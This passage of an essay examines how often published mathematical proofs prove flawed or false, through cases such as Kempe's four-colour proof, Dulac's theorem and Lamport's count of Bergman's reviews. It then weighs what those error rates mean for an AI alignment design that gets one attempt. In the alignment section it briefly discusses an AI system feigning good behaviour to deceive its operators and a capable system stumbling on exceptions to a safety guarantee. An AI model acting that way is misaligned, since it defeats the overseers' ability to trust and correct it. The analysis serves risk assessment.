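# How often confident foundational results in mathematics and computer science turn out wrong, and what that implies for an AI alignment design that gets one attempt

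## What a proof guarantees, and why having one attempt matters

Mathematics has a stronger reputation for certainty than any other field, and computer science shares some of it when researchers prove that an algorithm or an encryption scheme has a certain property. The reputation is mostly deserved, but mathematicians do publish wrong proofs, occasionally of false statements, and their colleagues sometimes build on them for years before anyone notices. How often this happens matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, because some of its researchers hope to rest the safety of a very powerful system on mathematical theory. If nobody could repair such a system after a failure, the theory would have to be right before anyone used it.

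### Theorems, lemmas and proofs

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. A lemma is a minor theorem used to prove a larger one. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) defines proof in two ways. Formally, a proof deduces consequences from a set of axioms by fixed rules. In practice, it is a sequence of arguments that "convinces an educated reader".

A classic example is the proof that no fraction has a square equal to 2. It uses the lemma that if the square of a whole number is even, the number is even. The lemma holds because an odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square, 4k² + 4k + 1, is odd. Now suppose some fraction p/q, in lowest terms, has a square equal to 2. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even and, by the lemma, p is even. Writing p as 2r gives 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r² and, by the lemma again, q is even. But then 2 divides both p and q, which contradicts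 the assumption that the fraction is in lowest terms. If the lemma were false, this proof would fail, although the theorem might still be true for some other reason.

A valid proof covers every case. If the premises are true and each step follows, the conclusion must be true, and no later discovery will overturn it. Testing individual cases cannot guarantee this. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

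That guarantee belongs to the complete argument, which journals almost never print. Authors skip steps they find obvious and cite other people's theorems without repeating the proofs. The physicist David Ruelle described human mathematics as "a sort of dance around an unwritten formal text" (quoted in Frans and Kosolosky, *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, 2014). Philosophers call the usual account of how the printed text relates to the unwritten one the Standard View. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) sets out versions of this view before arguing against it. For Jeremy Avigad, to judge a proof correct is in effect to judge that a formal derivation exists, one in which every step applies a stated rule. In Jody Azzouni's looser version, the printed proof persuades other mathematicians that such a derivation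 exists, without necessarily encoding it.

Weatherall and Wolfson think this has the order backwards. Logicians designed formal systems to fit arguments that mathematicians already accepted, so the formal counterpart cannot be what gives those arguments their worth. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) questions whether one can speak of *the* formal proof corresponding to a printed one, as both camps assume. The dispute matters less for reliability, since Weatherall and Wolfson grant that mathematicians can generally formalize a proof that is correct by ordinary standards. Either way, a printed proof is a competent person's report that a complete argument exists, with enough of the argument included for other competent people to agree, and that report can be wrong.

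### Who checks

According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians have come to accept proofs, the author checks a proof first, and the American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines leave the main responsibility for checking with the author. An editor then sends the paper to one or more referees, usually anonymous experts, who advise on whether to publish it.

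Journal editors disagree about whether referees should check every proof in detail. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhoveested the question in a survey of 27 editors, described by Frans and Kosolosky, and 11 answered. Five said referees should check all the proofs in detail and six said some of them, though one of the five added that, to be reasonable, he was happy with a referee who checked only some. The survey is tiny, and it covers what editors want rather than what referees do. The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson has written that, in his opinion, most papers in refereed journals are not really refereed. *Accepted proofs* (2023) says that a referee owes "a good, serious effort to verify the details", but not an assurance that the paper is correct.

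Refereeing can still work very well. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, questions from Nick Katz, one of the referees, exposed a gap, a step without adequate justification. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it about a year later, and the papers came out in May 1995. Fukui points out how unusual the circumstances were, since the best possible experts were reading the most important result in decades under worldwide attention.

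After publication, the people who use a result are left to check it. Some read the proof closely, but others told the education researcher Keith Weber that they do not. One professor said of a proof, "If it is in a journal, I assume it is [correct]." Part of the reason is that applying a theorem often takes different knowledge from understanding its proof, as Stoimenow (2012) observes in *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing*. Stoimenow adds that a flaw in the proof puts everything that depends on the theorem in doubt, unless somebody has another proof.

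If a reader finds a mistake, the journal may correct the paper with an erratum or withdraw it with a retraction, but neither is automatic. Joseph Grcar found that mathematics journals publish corrections at a much lower rate than journals in other fields, and Frans and Kosolosky doubt that this is because mathematics papers contain fewer errors. They cite the mathematician Hill, who found counterexamples to a published paper. By his account, the journal's correction left out many of the flaws and introduced a new error, and more than two years later he was still trying to get the counterexamples published.

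So mathematicians do repair errors, but slowly and unevenly. Azzouni argues that mathematics is distinctive because, once an error surfaces, mathematicians give up the false result and whatever depended on it, however much that is and however late. William Thurston, a Fields medalist, defended this system in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He thought it worked pretty well, and that the community's "social standard of validity" was more reliable than formal documents.

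### What a proof assistant does

Thurston wrote before proof assistants were practical for most research mathematics. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software that checks every logical step of a proof. It can only check proofs written in a formal language, so someone (lately, often an AI system) must first translate the definitions, the statement and the proof into that language. This translation is called formalization. A small program called the kernel, which contains the rules of the logic and little else, makes the final check. The rest of the software can search for steps and fill in routine ones, but the kernel checks whatever it produces, so a bug outside the kernel should not let a bad step through.

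Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. In Lean the statement takes two lines:

```
theorem fermat (x y z n : ℕ) (hx : 0 < x) (hy : 0 < y) (hn : 2 < n) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

The first line introduces four natural numbers and three assumptions about them, labelled hx, hy and hn. The second line is the conclusion. A proof would come next, and finding one took Wiles seven years. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a version without the positivity assumptions. Zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so that version is false. The statement still compiles, though any attempted proof of it would fail. Somebody therefore still has to read the statement and decide whether it means what it should.

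Formalizing a proof is a good way to turn a vague doubt about it into a precise one. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had submitted a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought the paper very probably contained a mistake, declined to look for it, and suggested formalizing the proof in Lean. Fukui spent months doing so with AI coding agents. At the last step he had to state as a separate claim something his manuscript had passed over, and he saw that he had never proved it.

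Proof assistants can now check even the largest results. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Anthropic's model Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Within a day, without any referee, other people had rebuilt it and run several independently written checkers on it, and two organizations that maintain Lean and its library had certified both the statement and the proof. Most mathematics, though, has still been checked only by authors, referees and colleagues, without a proof assistant.

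### Error rates and reference classes

To judge how far to trust a theorem in which nobody has yet found an error, one has to look at how often similar theorems turned out to be wrong. The reference class is the group of past results used to judge a new case, and its error rate is the share of those results that are flawed or false. A proof can be flawed even if its theorem is true.

The estimated error rate depends on which papers are counted. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard reports that by 12 November three had been retracted because of a sign error, all of them papers without Lean code. That is 0.4% of the whole release. But for a new paper from the same source without Lean code, the better reference class is the roughly 400 papers of that kind, and their retraction rate is nearly 0.8%. None of the papers with Lean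 code had been retracted, but in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. These are rates of retraction after about a month, and the rate of error can only be the same or higher, because readers may not have found every error. A batch of AI-written papers a few weeks old is also a poor reference class for a theory that human specialists have been reading for ten years.

### The one-attempt premise

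A one-attempt design must succeed on its first real use, because failure would prevent any correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that AI alignment allows only one attempt. His argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is roughly as follows. Above some level of capability, an AI system with the wrong goals could kill everyone. Below that level, engineers can experiment, fail and learn. But a more capable system has options that weaker ones lacked, and some problems may not appear until it has them. His main example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its operators. The first operation at the dangerous level therefore tests things that no safe experiment could, and there "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors".

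Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which alignment ideas succeed. He would accept a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, so he is not asking for perfection. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, presented their argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. Adler's review of the book stresses their other claim, that humanity could solve the problem if it had do-overs, as the pioneers of flight did.

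Engineers can build in a way to fix a system later, but a mistake can destroy their ability to use it. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives the example of Viking 1, a Mars lander that could receive software updates from Earth. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so nobody could reach the lander again to correct the mistake.

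People who expect alignment to proceed by testing and correction mostly accept that there will be a first dangerous use, but they disagree about how much anyone can know by then. OpenAI's March 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's approach as "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in a reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 essay that researchers can expect plenty of feedback from experiments, enough to use "more traditional R&D methodology". Sam Marks added that AI systems may start to deceive before they are good at it, which would leave time to respond. (Both passages appear in a comment on *Irretrievability*.) Another commenter, under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, grants that the safe and dangerous regimes differ but thinks they may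 be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff using a new long-running model internally saw failures that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. Trial and error worked here as its advocates say it should, but the failures were survivable, so the case doesn't test the disputed step. Christiano himself is guarded about that step. Introducing the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano thinks current fixes will help for the next few model generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

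Yudkowsky says that experiments on weaker systems teach something but not enough, while his critics think they may teach enough, and nobody has a measurement that would settle the disagreement. MIRI considers this uncertainty a reason to wait. In its response to OpenAI's document, it argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing extinction, people should not build it until they know how to avoid that.

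In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky denies ever having thought that mathematics could prove an AI safe, and calls this "not a kind of thing that math can do in principle". A person can believe that alignment gets only one attempt without hoping for a mathematical guarantee, and vice versa. The hard case is a design that gets one attempt and relies on a mathematical guarantee.

Suppose an alignment design does get only one attempt, and engineers had based it on Wiles's proof as it stood in June 1993. The design might still have worked, because the theorem was true, but the proof had a gap that took a year to fill. That delay did little harm in mathematics, because Wiles could go back to work and everyone else could wait. Much of the discipline's reliability comes from having unlimited retries, which Yudkowsky says alignment lacks. A one-attempt design therefore depends on the share of theorems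 that are right on the day somebody first relies on them, which is lower than the share that will still stand after a century of use. For such a design, an error that some reader would have caught ten years later is as serious as one that nobody would ever have caught.

Checking before the attempt still helps, whether by more readers, by formalization or by trials on weaker systems. But there is no chance to correct errors afterwards, as errata and retractions normally allow. An error would be worst in a theorem that operators can always correct the system, because a failure there would remove the means of repair, as it did with Viking's antenna. If the critics are right that test results carry over from weaker systems, a bad lemma wastes only a round of experiments, and the error rate of human-checked theory matters much less.

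## Deciding what counts as a wrong result

Collections of mathematical errors define "error" differently. Brent (2021), in *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors*, counts an unjustified assumption as an error even if the theorem is true. *Proofs of false statements* takes up a question from Mark Dominus, who looked for "major screw-ups", meaning flawed proofs of false statements that people accepted for a significant time. Brent includes Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Dominus's definition excludes because the theorem is true. An error rate based on Brent's definition will therefore be higher, possibly many times higher, and someone deciding whether to rely on a theorem needs to know which kind of error the rate refers to. Five grades of error are enough for most purposes.

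| Grade | What is wrong | What happens to someone who built on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A misprint or miscalculation that any competent reader can fix | Usually nothing, unless they copied the faulty line |
| Filled gap | A step lacked justification, and somebody later supplied it | Their work stands, though for a time they had less reason to trust it than they thought |
| Open statement | Nobody can repair the proof, and nobody knows whether the theorem is true | Their work becomes conditional: it holds if the theorem does |
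| False statement | The theorem as printed is untrue | Whatever needed the theorem fails, or needs a new argument |
| Misread statement | The theorem and proof are correct, but users took the theorem to mean something else | Their work may fail although a referee would find no error |

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that regions sharing a border, not just a corner, have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. He aimed to colour each map by first colouring a smaller one. Every map has a region with at most five neighbours, so he removed that region, coloured the rest with four colours, and put it back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. The difficult case is when they use all four.

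The argument is correct for a region with four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Mathematicians now use the term Kempe chain for the red neighbour together with every region that can be reached from it through red and green regions alone. Swapping red and green throughout the chain gives another valid colouring, because any red or green region bordering the chain already belongs to it. If the chain doesn't include the green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green, and the middle region can be red. If the chain does include the green neighbour, the chain and the middle region form a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. No blue–yellow chain can cross that ring, so swapping blue and yellow in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged, and the middle region can be blue.

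When a region's five neighbours use all four colours, one colour appears twice. The difficult case is when the colours around the region run blue, red, green, yellow, red. Call the red neighbour between blue and green R1, and the one between yellow and blue R2. If no blue–green chain joins the blue and green neighbours, swapping those two colours in the chain that starts at the blue neighbour frees blue for the middle region. The same method works if no blue–yellow chain joins the blue and yellow neighbours. If both chains exist, the blue–green chain and the middle region form a ring that separates R1 from the yellow neighbour, so a red–yellow swap starting at R1 turns R1 yellow and leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged. The blue–yellow ring likewise separates R2 from the green neighbour, so a red–green swap starting at R2 turns R2 green. Kempe made both swaps so that no neighbour would be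 red and the middle region could be.

Either exchange works alone. But both rings contain blue regions and can cross at one of them. Beyond the crossing, the areas that confine R1's chain and R2's chain overlap. A yellow region in R1's chain can then border a green region in R2's chain, and the two exchanges turn both regions red. Making the exchanges one after the other doesn't fix the argument, because the first can turn a yellow region in the blue–yellow ring red, and then nothing keeps R2's chain away from the green neighbour.

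In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's method fails. The map can still be coloured with four colours, so it refutes the method but not the theorem. Charles de la Vallée-Poussin made the same point in 1896 with a map of only 15 regions. Heawood also used part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours always suffice. Brent writes that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used some of Kempe's ideas in the first correct proof, in 1976, which relied on a computer to check 1,834 configurations. That proof also contained slips, which they corrected in a book in 1989.

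Kempe's theorem remained open for 86 years before it was proved. Anyone who relied only on the existence of a four-colouring was safe throughout, but anyone who used Kempe's proof as a procedure for colouring maps was relying on a different statement, that the procedure always works. That statement is false, because on Heawood's map the procedure colours two bordering regions red.

### Statements that were false

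Kurt Gödel made a mistake about formulas that begin "for all x and y there are z₁, z₂, … such that", with no later "for all". In 1932 he showed that this class is decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can tell whether any world could make a given formula in it true. The next year he showed that if any world makes such a formula true, a finite one does. He added, without printing a proof, that "by the same method" one could allow formulas containing the identity sign, "=".

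Identity lets a formula say that at most one thing has some property (for all x and y, if both have it, then x = y), which no formula without "=" can say. According to *Proofs of false statements*, people accepted Gödel's claim for over 30 years. Logicians then questioned it for nearly 20 more, until Goldfarb (1984), in *The Unsolvability of the Gödel Class with Identity*, constructed a formula of this kind that is true in some infinite world and in no finite one. He used it to encode problems that no procedure can solve. Goldfarb, Gurevich and Shelah, in *A Decidable Subclass of the Minimal Goedel Case with Identity*, note that the class is undecidable even when each formula has a single "there is". Nobody could have repaired a program that depended on Gödel's claim, because the procedure it needed does not exist, but a program that handled only formulas without "=" would have been unaffected.

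More people used Jan-Erik Roos's 1961 theorem, which concerns inverse limits. For example, a number has remainders on division by 10, 100, 1000 and so on. Each remainder determines the one before it, which is found by dropping a digit, and a consistent choice of all the remainders is an element of the inverse limit. Algebraists use a quantity called lim¹ to measure what can go wrong in such a limit. Roughly, if lim¹ is zero, a problem that can be solved at every finite stage can also be solved in the limit. For ordinary abelian groups, lim¹ is zero whenever the sequence meets a stability requirement called the Mittag-Leffler condition. Roos stated that the same holds in every abelian category (a general setting for this sort of algebra) with well-behaved infinite products.

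*A counterexample to a 1961 theorem in homological algebra* (Neeman, 2002, with an appendix by Pierre Deligne) disproves a theorem that, Neeman writes, many people had "known and used". To disprove it, he had to construct what he calls some strange abelian categories. Roos later proved a corrected version with an extra condition, which familiar examples such as modules over a ring satisfy. Users of the 1961 theorem therefore had to check which categories they had applied it to.

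An error can also spread when people reuse the argument rather than the theorem. Bernstein's *Proof errors*, a running list of published proofs that turned out to be wrong, quotes a 2018 paper by Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith about Baker's 1970 result. Julien Duval had found a flaw in Baker's argument, which other authors had reused in generalisations. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith showed that Baker's result was false and listed the other papers affected.

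### Withdrawn, and not known to be false

Sometimes authors know that their proof has failed but not whether the theorem is true. Bernstein gives three examples from two of the most selective journals in mathematics. Gen Nakamura and Gunther Uhlmann published a theorem in *Inventiones Mathematicae* in 1994 on whether measurements at the surface of an elastic body determine its properties inside. In 2003 they wrote that "we have not been able to prove the global result". Semyon Alesker withdrew a theorem from the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2007, eight years after publishing it, writing "We do not know if Theorem A is true". Daniel Biss and Benson Farb withdrew a theorem in 2009 that they had published in *Inventiones* in 2005, and said that the question "should be considered an open problem".

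These notices are carefully worded, and anyone tallying errors should not count the statements they leave open as false theorems or treat them as probably true. An open statement has not yet been proved or disproved, and it may turn out either way. For example, Biss and Farb had argued that finitely many elements can never generate a certain group associated with surfaces, but Mikhail Ershov and Sue He later proved that finitely many can for surfaces with enough holes.

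The immediate damage to someone who has built on the withdrawn theorem is the same in both cases. They can honestly restate their own result as "if Theorem A holds, then …", which is still useful for many purposes in pure mathematics but much less useful to an engineer.

### Dulac's theorem

The status of Henri Dulac's theorem on planar polynomial vector fields has changed several times. Such a field attaches an arrow to every point (x, y), with polynomials in x and y as the arrow's two components, and a particle moves by following the arrows. For instance, if the components are y + x(1 − x² − y²) and −x + y(1 − x² − y²), a particle on the unit circle goes round for ever, and a particle anywhere else except the centre spirals towards the circle. The circle is a limit cycle, a closed path with no other closed path nearby. In 1923 Dulac published a proof that every planar polynomial vector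 field has only finitely many limit cycles.

Yeung (2024), in *On the monograph "Finiteness Theorems for limit cycles"*, explains where Dulac's proof went wrong. If there were infinitely many limit cycles, they would have to pile up somewhere, and the hard case is when they pile up on a loop made of resting points and the paths joining them. Suppose a path starts at distance x from such a loop, on a short line drawn across it, and goes round once before crossing the line again. The return map gives the path's distance from the loop at that second crossing, and the path is closed if that distance is still x. Dulac found a series that approximates the return map near x = 0. He then assumed without proof that if the series is just x, the map is exactly x, in which case every nearby path is closed and none is a limit cycle.

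That does not follow. The function x + e^(−1/x) sin(1/x) also has the series x, because e^(−1/x) shrinks faster than any power of x and is already about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at x = 0.01. Yet the function leaves infinitely many separate values unchanged: 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π) and so on. Dulac needed to show that no return map behaves like this.

Yulij Ilyashenko noticed the gap in Dulac's proof in 1981 while lecturing on the problem, according to the timeline in *Limit cycles of planar vector fields* (2018). He and Jean Écalle independently published full proofs in 1991–92, both much longer than Dulac's. The timeline describes Dulac as right in principle and "just" incomplete, which would make this a filled gap.

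Three years after that verdict, Ilyashenko told a conference that his own proof had a flaw. One of its changes of coordinates can turn real numbers into complex ones, and his way of getting back to real numbers destroys a property that the proof needs. Yeung, who had set out in 2020 to write a more accessible version, then found another mistake. The proof requires every nonzero series of the relevant type to have a leading term, because that term rules out endless oscillation. Ilyashenko's argument for this depends on a claim that a certain expression belongs to a certain class of functions, and Yeung gives a counterexample. He also corrects, in passing, a minor calculation error in the last term of the printed expression. He does not say that the theorem is false, and he shows that Ilyashenko's method still works for some kinds of loop. A refereed version of his paper appeared as *Dulac's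 Theorem Revisited* (2025), and *A maximum modulus theorem for functions admitting stokes phenomena* (Palma-Marquez and Yeung, 2025) has since treated specific cases of the theorem.

Nobody disputes Écalle's proof, but Yeung reports that the community has not digested it and that it still lacks an accessible, detailed version. Yeung conjectures that someone could write one without new difficulties, though he admits it is odd that nobody has. He also thinks that having two proofs did harm by blocking further work on the problem and drawing attention away from partial results.

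Specialists describe the theorem's status in different ways. In October 2026 Chen, Xiao and Zhang, in *Some new criteria for the uniqueness of limit cycles in Rayleigh-Liénard systems*, wrote that Ilyashenko and Écalle had "proposed" new proofs, and mentioned Yeung's gap. In November Liu, Qin and Sun (2026), in *A power lower bound for the Hilbert numbers*, wrote that the two had proved the theorem. Both papers also mention a new route to it, OpenAI's proof of the stronger result that for each degree a single finite bound covers every field. *Hierarchical Melnikov Realization* (2026) dates the proof's release to 6 October, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes it as a 160-page manuscript that does not assume Ilyashenko's or Écalle's theorem. Only a companion result about a special family of fields has been formalized, so the main proof still needs the kind of reading that Écalle's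 never got. OpenAI's own notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), warn that some unformalized results "could have issues".

(The stronger theorem also shows how easily someone could misread Dulac's. "Every field has finitely many limit cycles" does not promise one bound for all fields of a given degree, since the number could be finite for each field and still grow without limit from field to field.)

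*A note on Hilbert 16th Problem* (2024) mentions the possible gap and says that its results do not rely on the finiteness theorems. Liu and colleagues point out that their lower bounds on the number of limit cycles do not need finiteness either. This is a sensible response for authors who can choose what to depend on and who hear about the gap in time.

A careful reviewer would have classed Dulac's theorem as sound in 1950, open in 1985 and a filled gap in 2000. Any count of errors by grade therefore holds only as of a certain date, since later readers can change the grades in either direction.

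### What a design depends on

Whether a design works depends on the truth of the statements behind it, so a false statement can break it. A flawed proof of a true statement, such as Kempe's proof of the four color theorem or Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, removes only the reason for believing the statement.

A theorem can be false only if something in its proof, including the results it cites, is wrong. This gives a simple relation:

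chance that the statement is false = (chance that the proof is flawed) × (chance that the statement is false, if the proof is flawed)

If, hypothetically, 10% of the proofs in a pool are flawed and a fifth of those have false conclusions, then 2% of the theorems are false. Using 10% as the risk to a design would overstate it fivefold. Ignoring flawed proofs because their theorems are usually true would also be a mistake, since nobody knows when a theorem is used which proofs are flawed or which of the flawed ones have false conclusions.

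The stories above can't be used to estimate the second factor, because people remember them for being striking, but they do suggest that it varies. Anyone can test the four-colour theorem on a new map, so if it were false, people would have had many chances to find a counterexample. Roos's theorem failed only in categories that nobody had a reason to construct before Neeman. When a proof turns out to be wrong, the statement seems more likely to be true if people can test it on many examples. A theorem about AI systems that nobody has built yet would have few.

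Theorems that are true apart from rare exceptions are harder to grade. *Proofs of false statements* counts theorems that "neglected some edge case" as essentially correct. That is often fair for a mathematician, who can add the missing condition. Some exceptions are harmless even without a correction. Heawood conjectured a formula for the number of colours needed for maps on different surfaces, such as seven on a doughnut. The formula is right for every surface except the Klein bottle, where it gives seven although six are enough, so anyone who relied on it would still have enough colours.

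Brent describes a near miss that did more damage. In 2016 Vassilev-Missana published an identity in a refereed journal that relates sums over the prime numbers to the Riemann zeta function. Written out as series, its two sides have the same coefficient for every whole number n from 1 to 29. At n = 30, which is 2 × 3 × 5, one side has −2 and the other has 0. The exceptions are the products of three or more different primes, which are rare among small numbers but eventually make up more than half of all whole numbers. Léo Agélas used the argument in a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which he sent to Brent in 2021. Brent found that the proof failed because the identity was false. A numerical check at s = 2 would have shown the problem, since the two sides differ there by about 0.6%.

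Even truly rare exceptions can be dangerous, depending on how a system encounters them. Suppose a safety guarantee fails on one input in a billion. A system that meets a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of hitting a bad one. A process that tries a billion random inputs has about a 63% chance, and one that can tell where to look may need only a few tries. Attackers look for exceptions on purpose, but a capable AI system might also find them by accident while searching for a plan that scores well.

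For a one-attempt design, a theorem with rare exceptions counts as false unless the designers know the exceptions and can show that none of them applies to the design. After 2002, Neeman's readers could check their categories against the corrected theorem, but until then people using the theorem did not know there was anything to check.

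## Counting errors across the published literature

Measuring an error rate requires choosing a pool of papers without knowing which are wrong, then checking all of them or a random sample. The choice of pool can determine the result. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013), Thomas Hales quotes a count of more than a thousand false proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem that appeared between 1908 and 1912. Every claimed proof of the full theorem in those years was wrong, since nobody had a correct one until the 1990s, but that 100% error rate doesn't show how often ordinary papers are wrong.

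Hales also repeats a remark by Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, that proofs are wrong "half the time". *Mathematical Reviews* prints experts' short reviews of published journal papers. A reader's comment under Shape of Code's *What is the error rate for published mathematical proofs?* makes a similar claim and traces it to a 1983 book by Gila Hanna. In that book, an unnamed former editor of the same publication estimates that about half of proofs are incomplete or faulty, but calls their theorems "essentially true". The two editors may be the same person. An editor there sees many reviews, so the impression is some evidence, but nobody can calculate its margin of error.

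### Bergman's reviews

The closest thing to a real count comes from a single reviewer. George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, wrote 84 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews* and read the papers carefully. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport sorted the reviews and reported in *Errors in Proofs* (2019) that 28 described an error, and 11 of those 28 described a false result.

Lamport counts as an error any incorrect statement, in a proof or a result, that the author believed to be correct. This excludes misprints but includes repairable false steps. In a later version of the tally he used a narrower definition, describing the same 28 as serious errors and "not easily corrected mistakes". For about ten years he had also told audiences that a third of refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. The 2019 note corrects this to say that a third contain incorrect proofs *or* theorems.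 His original wording overstated the share of false results by a factor of about two and a half.

If the 84 papers were a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 24% to 44% for the share with errors and about 7.5% to 22% for the share with false results. (An interval calculated this way contains the true rate in about 95% of random samples.) Of the 28 papers with errors, 11 had false results, which suggests that a statement with a flawed proof has roughly a 39% chance of being false, with an interval of about 24% to 58%. The true figure may be lower, since reviewers are probably more likely to notice and report an error that makes the theorem false.

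These intervals account only for random sampling error, and the papers Bergman reviewed were not a random sample. They were all in his own area, mostly ring theory. Lamport sees no reason to expect other fields to be much different, but Bernstein (2025), in *The error rate of algorithm analyses*, gives several. Authors in one area may be careless, or the way Bergman came to review these papers may have favoured bad ones. Bernstein also cites Timothy Gowers's observation that some kinds of mathematics progress by combining many existing results, which gives a proof more chances to rest on a false one.

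Lamport acknowledges that his sorting is subjective too, because he had to guess what each author believed. He is reassured that he sorted the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and found 17 errors both times. But on the second pass he couldn't decide about one review, and he put it in the "no error" column so that the totals would match. Counting it as an error would only raise the rate from 33% to 35%, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks. Bernstein complains that Lamport doesn't list the errors, so anyone who wants to check a few has to redo the whole exercise, which Lamport invites people to do.

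Two of the papers without errors only corrected mistakes that Bergman had reported earlier, and leaving them out raises the rate to 28 out of 82, or 34%. Bergman presumably also missed some errors, so a third is more likely to be too low than too high for the papers he read.

Eight of the first 51 papers contained false results. In two of these eight, the theorems were false because they relied on results from two other papers in which Bergman had also found errors. The reasoning in the two papers that cited them may have been perfect, and a referee who checked only that reasoning would have found nothing wrong. Two out of eight is too few to give a useful rate (the interval runs from 7% to 59%), but it shows that errors can spread from one paper to another even within a sample this small. The papers were therefore not independent, so the intervals above are a little too narrow.

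### Why so few papers get a correction

Joseph Grcar's 2013 survey of corrections gives a very different picture. According to Bernstein, Grcar found that in almost every area of mathematics well under 1% of papers had received an erratum. A third of papers can be flawed and fewer than 1% corrected if most flaws never reach the stage of a printed correction. Leaving aside errata that fix only misprints:

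share of papers with an erratum = (share that are flawed) × (chance that somebody reads a flawed paper carefully) × (chance that this reader spots the flaw) × (chance that the journal then prints a correction)

Each chance applies only to the flawed papers that got through the step before, so the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

Literatures with very different shares of flawed papers can have the same erratum rate. Suppose a third of papers are flawed, somebody carefully reads 20% of the flawed ones, those readers spot half the flaws, and journals print corrections for 30% of the flaws spotted. Then 1% of papers get an erratum. If only 2% of papers are flawed but each of the other three rates is 80%, about 1% of papers still get an erratum.

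Bergman's reviews remove two factors from the formula, because he read every paper carefully and Lamport counted the flaws reported in the reviews, whether or not a journal ever printed a correction. The share of papers he flagged is therefore the true rate multiplied by his chance of spotting a flaw. If he spotted four flaws in five, about 42% of the papers he read were flawed.

Nobody has measured the other factors well. Bernstein quotes Lamport's explanation that Bergman read the papers carefully and most other reviewers did not. He also quotes Davis, who wrote in 1972 that most proofs in research papers are "unchecked other than by the author". Hill's struggle to publish his counterexamples suggests that the last factor can be low as well, though it is only one case. Bernstein points out that all such testimony is anecdotal and would also be consistent with a low error rate.

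Grcar thinks the low rate of corrections reflects a culture that expects perfection and so discourages people from discussing mistakes. He sees no reason to believe that mathematicians make fewer errors than other researchers. Bernstein answers that there is an obvious reason, since pure logic is enough to recognize a complete proof. That is a fair reply, but journals rarely print complete proofs, and Bernstein gives no estimate of how much being able to check proofs by logic reduces errors.

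Suppose ring theory is typical, so that 13% of papers contain a false result, and journals issue errata only for those papers. An erratum rate of 1% then means that about one in 13 papers with a false result has received an erratum. At 7.5%, the bottom of Lamport's interval, the share is still only about one in seven. Some of the others have corrections elsewhere, as Roos's theorem did when Neeman published his counterexample, but a reader who looks only at the original journal won't see those corrections.

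Retractions are a worse measure of error than errata. Journals also retract papers for plagiarism and faked refereeing, which have nothing to do with whether a theorem is true. When mathematicians withdraw a theorem, they often do it in an erratum. Alesker's notice in the *Annals* and Biss and Farb's in *Inventiones* both have "Erratum" in the title, so a count of retractions could miss two main theorems that their authors withdrew. The three retractions among OpenAI's 722 papers are unusual because all three were for mathematical errors.

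The lack of an erratum is therefore almost no evidence that a theorem is correct. If a third of papers are flawed and 1% of papers, all of them flawed, have an erratum, then 32.7% of the papers without one are flawed, which is less than one percentage point below the rate for all papers.

### Bernstein's plan for a proper sample

Bernstein (2025) proposes a way to measure directly how often papers with proofs contain errors. He argues that existing evidence rules out neither of two hypotheses. The first is that fewer than 1% of these papers contain an error, because people nearly always check proofs carefully, and that a few notorious failures have spread unfounded distrust. If so, people who formalize ordinary proofs are mostly wasting their time. The second is that more than 50% contain an error, because authors are overconfident and hardly anyone checks.

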